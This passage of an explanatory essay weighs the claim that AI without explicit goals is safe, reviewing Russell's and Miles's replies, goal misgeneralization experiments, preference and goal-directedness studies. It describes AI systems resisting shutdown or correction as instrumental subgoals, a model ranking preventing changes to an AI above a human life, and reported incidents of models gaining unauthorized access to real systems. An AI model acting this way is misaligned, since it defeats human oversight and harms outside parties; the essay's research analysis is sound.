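# The objection that AI without explicit goals cannot be dangerous

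## The objection, its sources and the reply by Russell and Miles

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including unintended harm. Researchers in the field spend much of their time studying what a very capable machine would do if its goal differed, perhaps only slightly, from what people want. Many of them think the result could be catastrophic. One objection is that the danger comes entirely from the goal. On this view, a machine without a goal has no reason to harm anyone, so developers can avoid the danger by not giving it one.

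Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, lists this objection among bad reasons for ignoring AI risk. Rob Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, worked through ten such reasons in a 2020 video. Its title, "10 Reasons to Ignore AI Safety", is ironic, as Miles also thinks the reasons are bad.

### Why arguments about AI risk speak of goals

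An explicit goal is an objective that designers state in a system's code or instructions. For much of the history of AI, building a system meant writing down its objective. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls this the field's standard model, in which people choose a fixed, known objective and design a machine to optimize it. A route planner, for example, minimizes travel time.

The problem starts with the choice of objective. In a 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell gives the example of social media companies whose algorithms had the objective of getting users to click. He writes, without citing a study, that the algorithms learned to get more clicks by manipulating what users liked. In his example, nobody asked for manipulation, but nothing in the objective ruled it out.

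Miles described the same problem in Spencer Greenberg's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), an episode of the podcast *Clearer Thinking*. In the example, the owner of a company tells an AI system to make the balance of a bank account as large as possible. The objective leaves out other things the owner cares about, such as staying alive and the welfare of their family. Because time, money and materials are scarce, the system can nearly always increase the balance slightly by giving up something else. Miles said that even if the owner adds the twenty things they value most to the objective, the system can still sacrifice the twenty-first.

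A second step in the argument explains why such mistakes might be hard to undo. Instrumental subgoals are worth pursuing because they help with many other goals. Russell's favourite example is a robot whose job is to fetch coffee. The robot has no fear of death, but as Russell (2017) wrote on a slide in *Provably Beneficial AI*, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot that can reason about its own off-switch therefore has a reason to keep people away from it, solely because it has to fetch the coffee. Russell's other example on the slide is acquiring resources, which also improves the odds of achieving any primary goal. In a similarly titled essay, *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he credits Steve Omohundro with making the point about self-preservation in 2008.

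Miles gives the example of a robot told to get tea. It is about to knock over a vase that nobody told it to care about, and its owner runs to press the stop button. If the owner succeeds, the robot can't deliver the tea, so it treats the owner as an obstacle. A cleverer robot is a worse problem because it behaves well while the owner can reach the button, then breaks the vase later. Miles compares staying switched on to having money, which would help someone cure cancer, build a good stamp collection or win a marathon.

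Keeping one's goals unchanged is an instrumental subgoal too. Miles asks parents to imagine a pill that would make them perfectly satisfied with life if they killed their children. No parent would take it, because they would still have their old values when deciding. By the same reasoning, a capable machine with a bad objective would resist engineers who tried to correct it.

A goal alone does not produce this behavior. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, has the goal of winning and plays far better than any human, but it doesn't try to protect its power supply, because it considers only moves in Go. Miles therefore thinks the danger comes mainly from generality, the range of situations a system can reason about, and says that greater capability makes people more likely to lose the contest with it. He also admits that his reasoning relies on an idealized machine that works out the value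 of every possible outcome and picks the best. "Nothing in the real world actually behaves this way," he told Greenberg, but he claims that the problems grow as real systems come closer to the ideal.

The argument about coffee and off-switches also applies only to systems that are trying to achieve something, and the objection depends on this condition. In Liron Shapira's 2025 interview *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, Miles called the tendency toward instrumental subgoals a fact "about the world and about plans and about goals" that applies when an agent is trying to achieve something. An agent in this sense is a system that chooses and takes actions over time to bring about outcomes. Russell sometimes uses the word more loosely. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he counts anything that perceives and acts as an agent, including a thermostat, which nobody expects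 to defend itself.

### Three claims that people run together

The best-known argument that the danger of AI comes from its goals is about bad goals in particular. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker has written that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". On his account, people who tell these stories assume that a very intelligent robot would want to depose its masters. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then directing AI research at Facebook, said there was "no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts" or jealousy, and that machines would have such destructive emotions only if people built them in.

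Russell quotes Pinker and LeCun in his 2019 article and answers them with the coffee argument. He says that even if people leave self-preservation out, the machine will acquire it as a subgoal of any objective they do put in. "Any" is a little strong, and Miles, who allows for edge cases, claims only that the tendency holds for a very broad range of goals. The argument is still a good answer to Pinker and LeCun, since neither quoted passage proposes a machine with no objective. But it works only if the machine has an objective for self-preservation to serve.

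LeCun has since argued for building objectives into AI systems rather than leaving them out. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes systems that plan their actions to minimize a cost function. The designers fix part of this function in advance, and learning cannot change that part. He calls the approach objective-driven AI and relies on the built-in objectives to keep such systems safe.

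Other people hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine will find the right goals by itself. Russell treats this as a common variant of the advice to avoid putting in objectives, and he thinks David Hume refuted it in the eighteenth century. The modern statement of the refutation is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. In Russell's example, making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to refuse addresses divisible by 17. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its assigned goals would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell replies that it might well understand the trouble, but its objective would give that trouble no weight.

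A related suggestion is to let the machine choose its own goals. In his essay, Russell points out that the machine would need criteria for choosing. Those criteria are themselves objectives ("meta-objectives"), and people would face the same problem of getting them right.

The proposal to give AI no explicit goals is harder to dismiss. Someone who makes it can accept everything Russell and Miles say about bank balances, vases and off-switches. They can agree that people are bad at stating what they want and that a machine with a badly stated goal may resist changes to it, since these are their reasons for not stating a goal. They also don't need to believe that intelligence brings good character.

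Russell himself can sound like a supporter of the objection. In his 2017 slides, he asks how to stop a robot from disabling its off-switch and answers, "robot isn't given an objective!" He means that the robot should serve human objectives while remaining uncertain what they are, so his robot still has a purpose.

### Russell's list and Miles's video

Russell's 2017 slides list ten "reasons not to pay attention" to AI risk, each with a short rebuttal. The fourth is "Just don't have explicit goals for the AI system", and his full reply is "We need to steer straight, not remove the steering wheel." Another set of his slides, *AI: The Story So Far*, gives the same objection and reply.

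In the essay, however, he uses the steering-wheel line against the suggestion that a machine choose its own goals, and it comes after an argument about meta-objectives. The slides give the line without that argument. A line that suits one proposal does not obviously suit the other, because a machine that chooses its goals ends up with goals, while the two sides disagree about whether a machine without explicit goals ends up with any.

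Miles took this material to a much larger audience. He left a PhD in AI in 2011 to concentrate on explaining AI safety to the public, and his videos have had millions of views. He described the video to Shapira as "just addressing a series of bad arguments". A later blog post, *10 reasons to ignore AI safety*, credits the ten reasons to Russell and words them a little differently from the 2017 slides. The fourth reason is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can, will not have bad goals unless humans put them in. The fifth is "We should have no explicit goals for AGI at all." The post therefore separates Pinker and LeCun's claim about bad goals from the proposal to leave goals out. The slides also separated them, but their closest point to the claim about bad goals came ninth, as advice not to put in "human" goals like self-preservation.

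Miles explains more fully in interviews why he expects capable systems to have goals. He told Greenberg that if a system is agent-like, "that means that it has goals that it's pursuing". This is close to a definition, and it leaves open whether a capable system has to be agent-like. He predicted to Shapira that AI systems will take over more and more of AI research while humans supervise less and less of it, and that this will produce extremely capable machines that "clearly do want things", though their makers will have only weak assurances about what those things are.

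In that forecast, nobody needs to program the machines' wants. Miles guesses that they would come out of training, and that the machines might care about getting right answers on benchmarks or about various things that went along with high scores. A training objective is the score, usually called a loss or a reward, used to adjust a system during training. It differs from an explicit goal because the trained system need not represent the score or aim at it. Russell has also come to talk about goals that nobody wrote down. In a lecture that New Savanna (2023) transcribed, he said that whether current training methods happen to make AI safe depends on "the type of goal that gets learned". Miles could not tell whether he thought his forecast was more likely than the alternatives or only more coherent as a story.

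The core of the reply is that acting competently means repeatedly choosing actions that lead to some results over others. A system that does this reliably, and finds another way when the first one fails, is in effect pursuing an objective, whether or not anyone wrote it down. If the designers leave the goal unstated, the system still has one, but they lose control over what it is, much as a moving car keeps going somewhere after its steering wheel is removed.

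Russell's reply has some theoretical support. He notes in the essay that AI researchers have largely settled on the idea of a rational agent, which acts to achieve its objectives as fully as it can. He adds that, according to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, any rational agent can be described as having a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. But this result doesn't show that every highly capable system is a rational agent. Russell's image of a car without a steering wheel has a similar gap, since it assumes that the car is on a motorway, where it is dangerous, and not in a garage, where it is harmless. A defender of the objection will say that an AI without goals is like the parked car, or perhaps more like a map.

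The defender needs three premises to support that answer. If any of them is false, the objection fails as a general guarantee of safety.

1. If nobody writes a goal into a system, the system has no goal. Otherwise developers who carefully leave the goal out may get one anyway, without knowing what it is.
2. A system can be highly capable without pursuing objectives. Otherwise the advice to build AI without goals amounts to advice not to build highly capable AI, which is a respectable position but a much more expensive one.
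3. A system that pursues no objective can do no serious harm. Otherwise AI without goals could still be dangerous by some other route, such as the uses people make of it.

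## Whether a system has a goal only if someone writes one in

Whether the first premise is true depends on what it takes to have a goal. On an internal standard, a system has a goal if it stores a description of some outcome and uses that description to choose what to do. On a behavioral standard, a system has a goal if assuming it has that goal is the best way to predict its behavior, regardless of what happens inside it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do whatever makes sense given them.

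### Thermostats, chess programs and trained agents

A thermostat barely meets either standard. It stores a target temperature and compares it with a sensor reading. Saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees predicts what it does on an ordinary day, but someone who knows the mechanism can also predict that it will keep heating a hot room if a bag of ice is resting against the sensor.

A traditional chess program searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to, using a rule that its programmers wrote. An opponent who has never seen the code can still predict that the program will take an undefended queen, by assuming that it is trying to win.

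The standards lead to different conclusions about agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and changes to get more reward. Russell points out that two popular kinds of reinforcement learning agent contain no representation of their objective. The reward comes from the training program, and the finished agent only turns observations into actions. But the agent may find its way through mazes it has never seen, and the natural way to predict its next turn is to ask where it is heading.

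A language model is harder to classify. The first stage of its training, pretraining, teaches it to predict text, and its apparent aims change with the conversation. In a 2026 post on what it calls the persona selection model, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggests that pretraining teaches a model to simulate characters and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Any goals would then belong mainly to the Assistant. Anthropic leaves open whether the later training also gives the model itself goals beyond producing plausible text.

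The behavioral standard, applied carelessly, fits any system, because one can always say that a system wants to do exactly what it does. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, addresses this problem in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) by asking what a system does in new situations. He imagines two programs that play tic-tac-toe equally well. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks up each position in a giant table. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The first program still plays perfectly, but the second loses to any half-competent opponent, so only the first looks as if it was trying to win.

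Shah discusses two other signs that people take as evidence of a goal. A system with a long-term goal would probably gather power and resources, though he regards this as a consequence of having a goal, not as part of the definition. People also tend to see a goal wherever they don't understand the mechanism, as they once explained rain and wind by gods. Shah would find the case for AI risk much weaker if it rested on this habit, because people would then be assuming that a clever machine has a goal just because nobody knows how it works. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes a stricter check, intervening on a system to see whether some mechanism in it stores and stabilizes a goal.

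Using the word "goal" only for objectives that somebody wrote down would make the premise true by definition, but it would not make anyone safer. The argument about coffee and off-switches applies to any system that keeps finding ways to bring about some outcome, wherever its objective came from.

### How training can produce a goal

A system can acquire a goal through training without anyone writing it in. Training starts with a network that acts more or less at random. The training program repeatedly scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make the actions that led to high scores more likely in similar situations. The algorithm never checks why the network acted as it did. If two tendencies score equally well, training may strengthen either one, or favor whichever is easier to learn.

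A memorized sequence of moves can score well when every training example is the same, but it fails when the examples vary. The tendencies that survive varied training are those that reach some result from many different starting points, which is a good part of pursuing a goal by Shah's test.

A system can learn to pursue a result its designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) compares training with evolution. Evolution selected humans for how many descendants they left, yet people tend to care more about things like food and love, which correlated with having descendants and were easier to pursue. The same thing can happen to a system whenever some feature of its environment correlates with the reward during training but not afterward. The paper describes this as a weak condition that most complex environments will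 meet.

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that an agent trained with reward need not want the reward. In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the trash going in, such as the ones for recognizing trash and picking it up. It doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button, because the robot had no such thoughts. If the room happens to have blue walls, Turner sees no more reason to expect the robot to end up caring about reward than about blue walls.

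Russell, by contrast, describes reinforcement learning agents as optimizing an objective that they know nothing about. The disagreement matters a good deal for predicting what such an agent will do but little for the first premise, because on both accounts the robot works toward something that is not written inside it. Turner's account doesn't make the robot harmless either. He expects a clever robot that cares about trash to leave the reward button alone, since pressing it would turn the robot into one that no longer puts trash away. The reasoning is the same as in Miles's pill example.

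Turner limits his argument to methods that adjust an agent's behavior directly, and he admits that he had not analyzed agents that start out as language models. That gap is serious today because a language model has been trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so it could already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen.

### The agent that ran past the coin

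Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments to show a trained agent competently pursuing the wrong goal, and presented them at a conference in 2022. Their main example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns a reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably.

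The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, getting the coin and going right had always earned the same reward, and the agent had learned to go right.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, so the raw scores are misleading. In a later rerun of the experiment, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference could come just from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

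Running right and running to the wall look the same in an ordinary level, so Langosco and colleagues also tested the agent with a wall it could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going. The agent has a second component, the critic, which estimates future reward, and its estimates were highest just before the wall. So the component that chooses actions had learned to move right instead of seeking the coin, while the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall.

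In another of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless. As far as anyone can tell from its behavior, the agent had come to pursue keys as an end in themselves, rather than only as a means of opening chests.

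The CoinRun failure is easy to fix. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could then find coins placed anywhere. But designers can only apply such a fix if they know which coincidence to remove, and the CoinRun researchers knew because they had created it.

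"Go right" is also a minimal goal, and a simple reflex might produce much of the same behavior. To distinguish the two, the researchers use a formal test that compares how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be under a policy that pursues nothing. They could calculate this only for a small grid world, not for CoinRun. In the grid world, a policy that kept heading for the goal's old location had a probability of more than 99.9% of being an agent by this definition, while one that had memorized a route and then got stuck had a probability of about 7%. The researchers also say that their experiments do not show an agent searching internally for the best way to meet an objective.

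A defender of the objection can also point out that somebody did write an objective for CoinRun, namely the reward for the coin. That is true, and the experiment is no example of a goal appearing from nowhere. But training needs some score to work with, so the advice to leave out explicit goals cannot also mean leaving out the training objective, unless it is advice to stop training AI systems. The designers of CoinRun wrote down exactly what they wanted and got an agent that did something else. If "go right" is a goal at all, nobody wrote it in, and I see no natural reading of the first premise on which

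 that could happen.

### Preferences that nobody specified

Language models are a more important case than game-playing agents, and the evidence about them is more mixed. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether they have consistent preferences about the state of the world. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and had them answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question with the options in both orders, since a model might favor whichever came first.

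The researchers then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. Their method gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that a model picks outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If x has an average utility 1 higher than y and the two variances add up to 1, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. When a model's answers contradict one another too often, no set of numbers fits them well.

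The fit improved as models got larger. One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing by coin flip would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, and the largest models produced one in under 1%. The researchers could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activations, so the rankings exist inside the models in some form. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

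Developers are unlikely to have chosen some of these preferences. The answers OpenAI's GPT-4o gave implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference if asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that these rankings come largely from the pretraining data, because large models from different companies have similar ones.

Two studies from June 2026 cast doubt on how much the rankings mean. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the same kind of choice between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The broad order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in different contexts. But on average 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For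 a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate at which a model would trade one for the other was about two and a half times the lowest.

Some of the changes were in preferences that worry safety researchers. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its prediction of what the user expects, so a model drafting a Reddit post may be choosing what a Reddit user would choose.

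Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work for what they prefer. They first confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences, since utilities fitted to some of the models' choices predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing. Then they gave the models writing and translation tasks, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was the best. The outcome was sometimes near the top of the model's own ranking and sometimes near the bottom. Other language models judged the work without knowing which kind of outcome it was done for.

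The work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, no better than chance. When directly told to make an effort, the models won 76.8% of comparisons with work on the same task without that instruction, so they were capable of doing better. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but they did not ignore the promises altogether. When success would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no sponsor. Poorer work makes the harmful outcome less likely, so this looks a little like pursuing a goal, though a half-hearted refusal would look much the same. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

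These results are weaker evidence against the premise than the CoinRun agent's behavior. Language models do acquire preferences that nobody wrote in, but a ranking of outcomes is not yet a goal. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the models did nothing extra to bring about the outcomes they ranked highly.

### Goals that come with the task

Even a model with no learned goals gets a goal when someone gives it a task. This is consistent with the first premise, because the user or operator writes the goal in. But it undermines the advice people draw from that premise, because developers can leave every objective out of a model and still sell it to customers who will give it tasks.

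In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. All four happened during security tests in which a model had to retrieve hidden information from a practice target. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits. The models kept working on the exercise, in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, and accessed systems unrelated to it.

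Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, and in some cases the models tried to stop. One model stopped its attack when it realized the target was real, but when the researchers reran it from earlier points, it usually carried on. Another knew it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

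The task explains what the models were trying to do, but not why they went so far. Anthropic describes two faults: the models were willing to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and they tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing. In a simulated version of one incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Nobody had asked for either fault, and Anthropic searched its training for the source of the biased reasoning but could not find a single root cause.

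## Whether a system can be highly capable without pursuing objectives

A calculator multiplies better than any mathematician and pursues no goal, so the second premise is true of narrow skills. The dispute is about broader abilities, such as running a laboratory or a company. Russell and Miles's reply assumes that acting competently at that level is a way of pursuing a goal. Some researchers have tried to show this using the mathematics of rational choice, and others by considering what it takes to finish a long task.

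### The money pump

According to coherence arguments, an agent whose preferences do not fit any utility function will accept deals that leave it worse off by its own standards. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page from a group that researches the future of AI, gives an example with fruit. Suppose an agent prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples, and will pay $1 for any swap it likes. Starting with an apple, it pays $1 to swap the apple for a quince, $1 to swap the quince for a pear, and $1 to swap the pear for an apple. It now has an apple again and $3 less. A trader could repeat this until the agent had no money left, so people call the scheme a money pump.

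No utility function fits these preferences, because the utility of an apple would have to be higher than itself. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem extends the idea to choices under uncertainty. It sets four conditions:

- The agent can compare any two options, even if it finds them equally good.
- Its preferences do not run in circles.
- If it ranks one option between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as the middle one.
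- Mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options does not change which of them it prefers.

An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it were calculating the expected utility of each action a,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

and taking the action with the highest total. The sum covers every possible outcome o, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(o) is its utility.

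Some people took this to show that advanced AI will have goals. They argued that a very intelligent agent would notice that it was paying for nothing and stop. Humans would then find no such mistakes in its choices, so they should expect it to behave as if it maximizes expected utility. A machine that maximizes something seems similar to the robot in Russell's coffee example.

### Why any behavior maximizes something

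Shah objects that the conclusion tells us nothing about what the machine will do. Take any system, and let h stand for a complete history of the world, including everything the system does. Define a utility function by

U(h) = 1 if h is the history that the system in fact produces, and 0 otherwise.

Whatever a system does, it maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that behavior. Shah's example is a robot that constantly twitches. The robot perfectly maximizes the function for its twitches, and it is hard to see how anyone could exploit it. But it will not defend its off-switch, because if someone turns it off, the function assigns 1 to the history in which it twitched until that moment and then stopped.

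The construction works because the theorem does not restrict what an agent may care about. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) gives the example of a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not pumped money out of the traveler, who wanted to spend time in Paris and then come back.

One could try to block the construction by counting only preferences about the state of the world at a given moment. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, considers this restriction in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) and argues that it excludes reasonable goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. You couldn't tell from the state of the world at any one moment whether that goal had been met, because the records could be missing or false.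 Ngo later lost confidence in the definitions he used in the post, though he still agrees with its general argument.

A better response is that nobody would build the twitching robot. Developers train AI systems by scoring their results, and none would reward one exact series of twitches. Shah agrees, but this response relies on facts about how people build AI, and the theorem adds nothing to them. He claims only that nobody can infer that a system has goals just from knowing that it is intelligent.

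### Whether coherence still pushes systems toward goals

Grace accepts that coherence doesn't rule out any behavior, but points out that it could still make some behavior more likely. She also distinguishes looking coherent from being coherent. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week and upgrades it to $7 for extra morning classes. It then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, $1 more than at the start, and can't attend the extra classes.

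If the program chooses purchases by weighing the user's money against a better membership, and weighs them differently each time, it wastes money by its own standards. This is true even though an observer could say that its goal was to make that sequence of purchases. The program therefore has a reason to change, and its makers have a similar reason to change it. Competition may also favor programs that weigh the two consistently.

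Grace expects a system that corrects itself in this way to end up close to where it started. A creature that values a red ball at ten to fifteen blue balls, for example, will more likely settle on twelve than develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. It will then pursue much the same things as before with less waste, so pressure toward coherence is usually also pressure toward goal-directedness. She doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and observes that hundreds of thousands of years of it have not made humans coherent. According to AI Impacts, to correct an inconsistency an agent would have to notice it, stand to lose enough to make it a priority, see the loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences.

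In the comments on Grace's post, Ngo replied that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to maximize expected utility. If the agent's behavior defines its preferences, the twitching robot again counts as a utility maximizer. If something inside the agent defines them, someone has to say what it is, and he thinks Grace does not. He compares utility to the health points of video game characters. People could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer too much damage, but a doctor would not learn much about livers by trying to design an artificial one with as many health points as possible.

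Shah answered that Grace had misunderstood which claim he was disputing. He accepted that if a system already cares about fairly simple things, coherence arguments imply something about how it will pursue them, but he denied that they show an intelligent system must care about anything. By the end, he and Grace largely agreed that coherence might turn weak goals into strong ones but would not create goals in a system that had none.

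The coherence argument therefore does not refute the second premise, but this gives developers only limited reassurance, because training can supply the weak goals. It is unclear how much the pressure matters in practice, since the models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment had consistent preferences but did nothing extra to satisfy them.

### What long tasks require

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a different argument, which doesn't depend on any theorem about preferences. MIRI's *The Problem* restates it as the claim that solving problems over a long period is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior".

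Long projects run into surprises. An experiment fails, or a supplier goes out of business, and the original plan no longer works. A system that moved on to a new target after each surprise would never finish. Suppose a project involves 100 surprises, and the system has the same chance of returning to its target after each one. If that chance is 99%, it will finish about 37% of such projects. If it is 90%, it will finish about one in 38,000.

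Soares says that a system which keeps returning to a target "wants" it in a behaviorist sense, whatever is going on inside. People might reasonably start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans whenever its opponent interferes with them but never stops trying to win. Critics had pointed out that ChatGPT did not seem to have goals and was bad at long projects. MIRI thinks these observations are connected, and expects AI systems to look more goal-oriented as they get better at long projects.

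Soares admits that his point is almost a tautology. If wanting something means returning to it after every obstacle, and long tasks require doing that, then a system that succeeds at long tasks wants something by definition. The definition still matters because the argument about off-switches relies only on wanting in this sense.

Whether such a system would resist being switched off depends on its goal. An agent that aims to finish a report by Friday unless someone tells it to stop might be extremely persistent in working around missing data and broken software, and still stop when told, because obeying that instruction is part of its aim. MIRI answers that developers are nowhere near being able to choose a system's aims so precisely. That would make goals hard to control, but it wouldn't show that competence requires dangerous ones.

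The argument also does not show that a system will keep pursuing a target after the task ends. A system could work with complete determination on one customer's project in the morning and on a rival's in the afternoon. The models in Anthropic's security incidents were similarly determined, though Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise. Soares thinks capable systems will pursue things nobody assigned, but he presents this as a second claim and says he gives even less argument for it.

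### How persistently models pursue a task

If Soares is right, systems that don't apply themselves to a goal should do badly at tasks with several parts, even if they are good at each part. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested something close to this. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities and resources it has to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

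GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the best average result that its abilities would allow. A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if those abilities are poor.

To estimate R*, the researchers divided each task into parts and tested the model on each part separately. In one task, the model had three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high, and had to build the tallest possible two-block tower. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. In a separate test, it only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used its errors there to simulate how well it would choose blocks if it measured just as carefully during the building task.

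Two blocks picked at random make a tower 15 cm high on average. The two tallest of four blocks make a tower that averages 17 cm. A model that could measure the blocks perfectly but built towers averaging 16.5 cm would score (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro had to build two towers of roughly equal height and measured each of five blocks once. Two of the readings were 10.17 and 10.29 cm, too close to tell apart when the typical error was about 1 cm. The model wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it went ahead without them and built a worse arrangement than it could have. Telling a model to "really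 go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to make it fully goal-directed.

These results partly support both sides. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks when that was its only task, but no better than the other models when it also had to work out the arrangement. So a model can have an ability and not apply it to the goal it was given, as the second premise requires. But the models also did worse as a result, as Soares would predict.

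The scores measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short. If so, a model that stopped measuring early could have been pursuing brevity.

Newer models keep to a task better in some settings. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximize the profits of a fictional hedge fund, and recent models mostly kept to that goal when the researchers pressured them to drop it. But when the researchers first gave them a record of a weaker agent drifting from the goal, they often drifted too. If these models had brought a strong goal of their own, the weaker agent's behavior should not have redirected them so easily.

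*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents would keep working until they had collected a required number of items, with a separate program checking the count. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, and Codex CLI, running GPT-5.4, completed many of the tasks that asked for 50 items. At 100 items, they succeeded in only three of nine attempts in each condition. Both companies have released stronger models since, so the limit is probably higher now, but the failures show that an agent can be good at every step of a job and still not finish it.

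*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the behaviour and internal activations of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, as it found its way across a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the path, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. The researchers could use the model's activations to reconstruct a rough map of the grid, including the goal's location, and plans several moves long. A goal given in a prompt can therefore be represented inside the model, at least while the task lasts.

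### Whether capable models fail in a consistent direction

A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way repeatedly. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that people who fear such a system assume a superintelligent AI would be "supercoherent", whereas humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, are often "a hot mess" of conflicting aims. He and others later tested the idea on language models.

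Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. A bathroom scale that always reads 2 kg too high has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. One that reads 2 kg too high half the time and 2 kg too low the other half has no bias and a variance of 4. The study's main measure, "error-incoherence", is the variance divided by the total error, so it is 0 for the first scale and 1 for the second.

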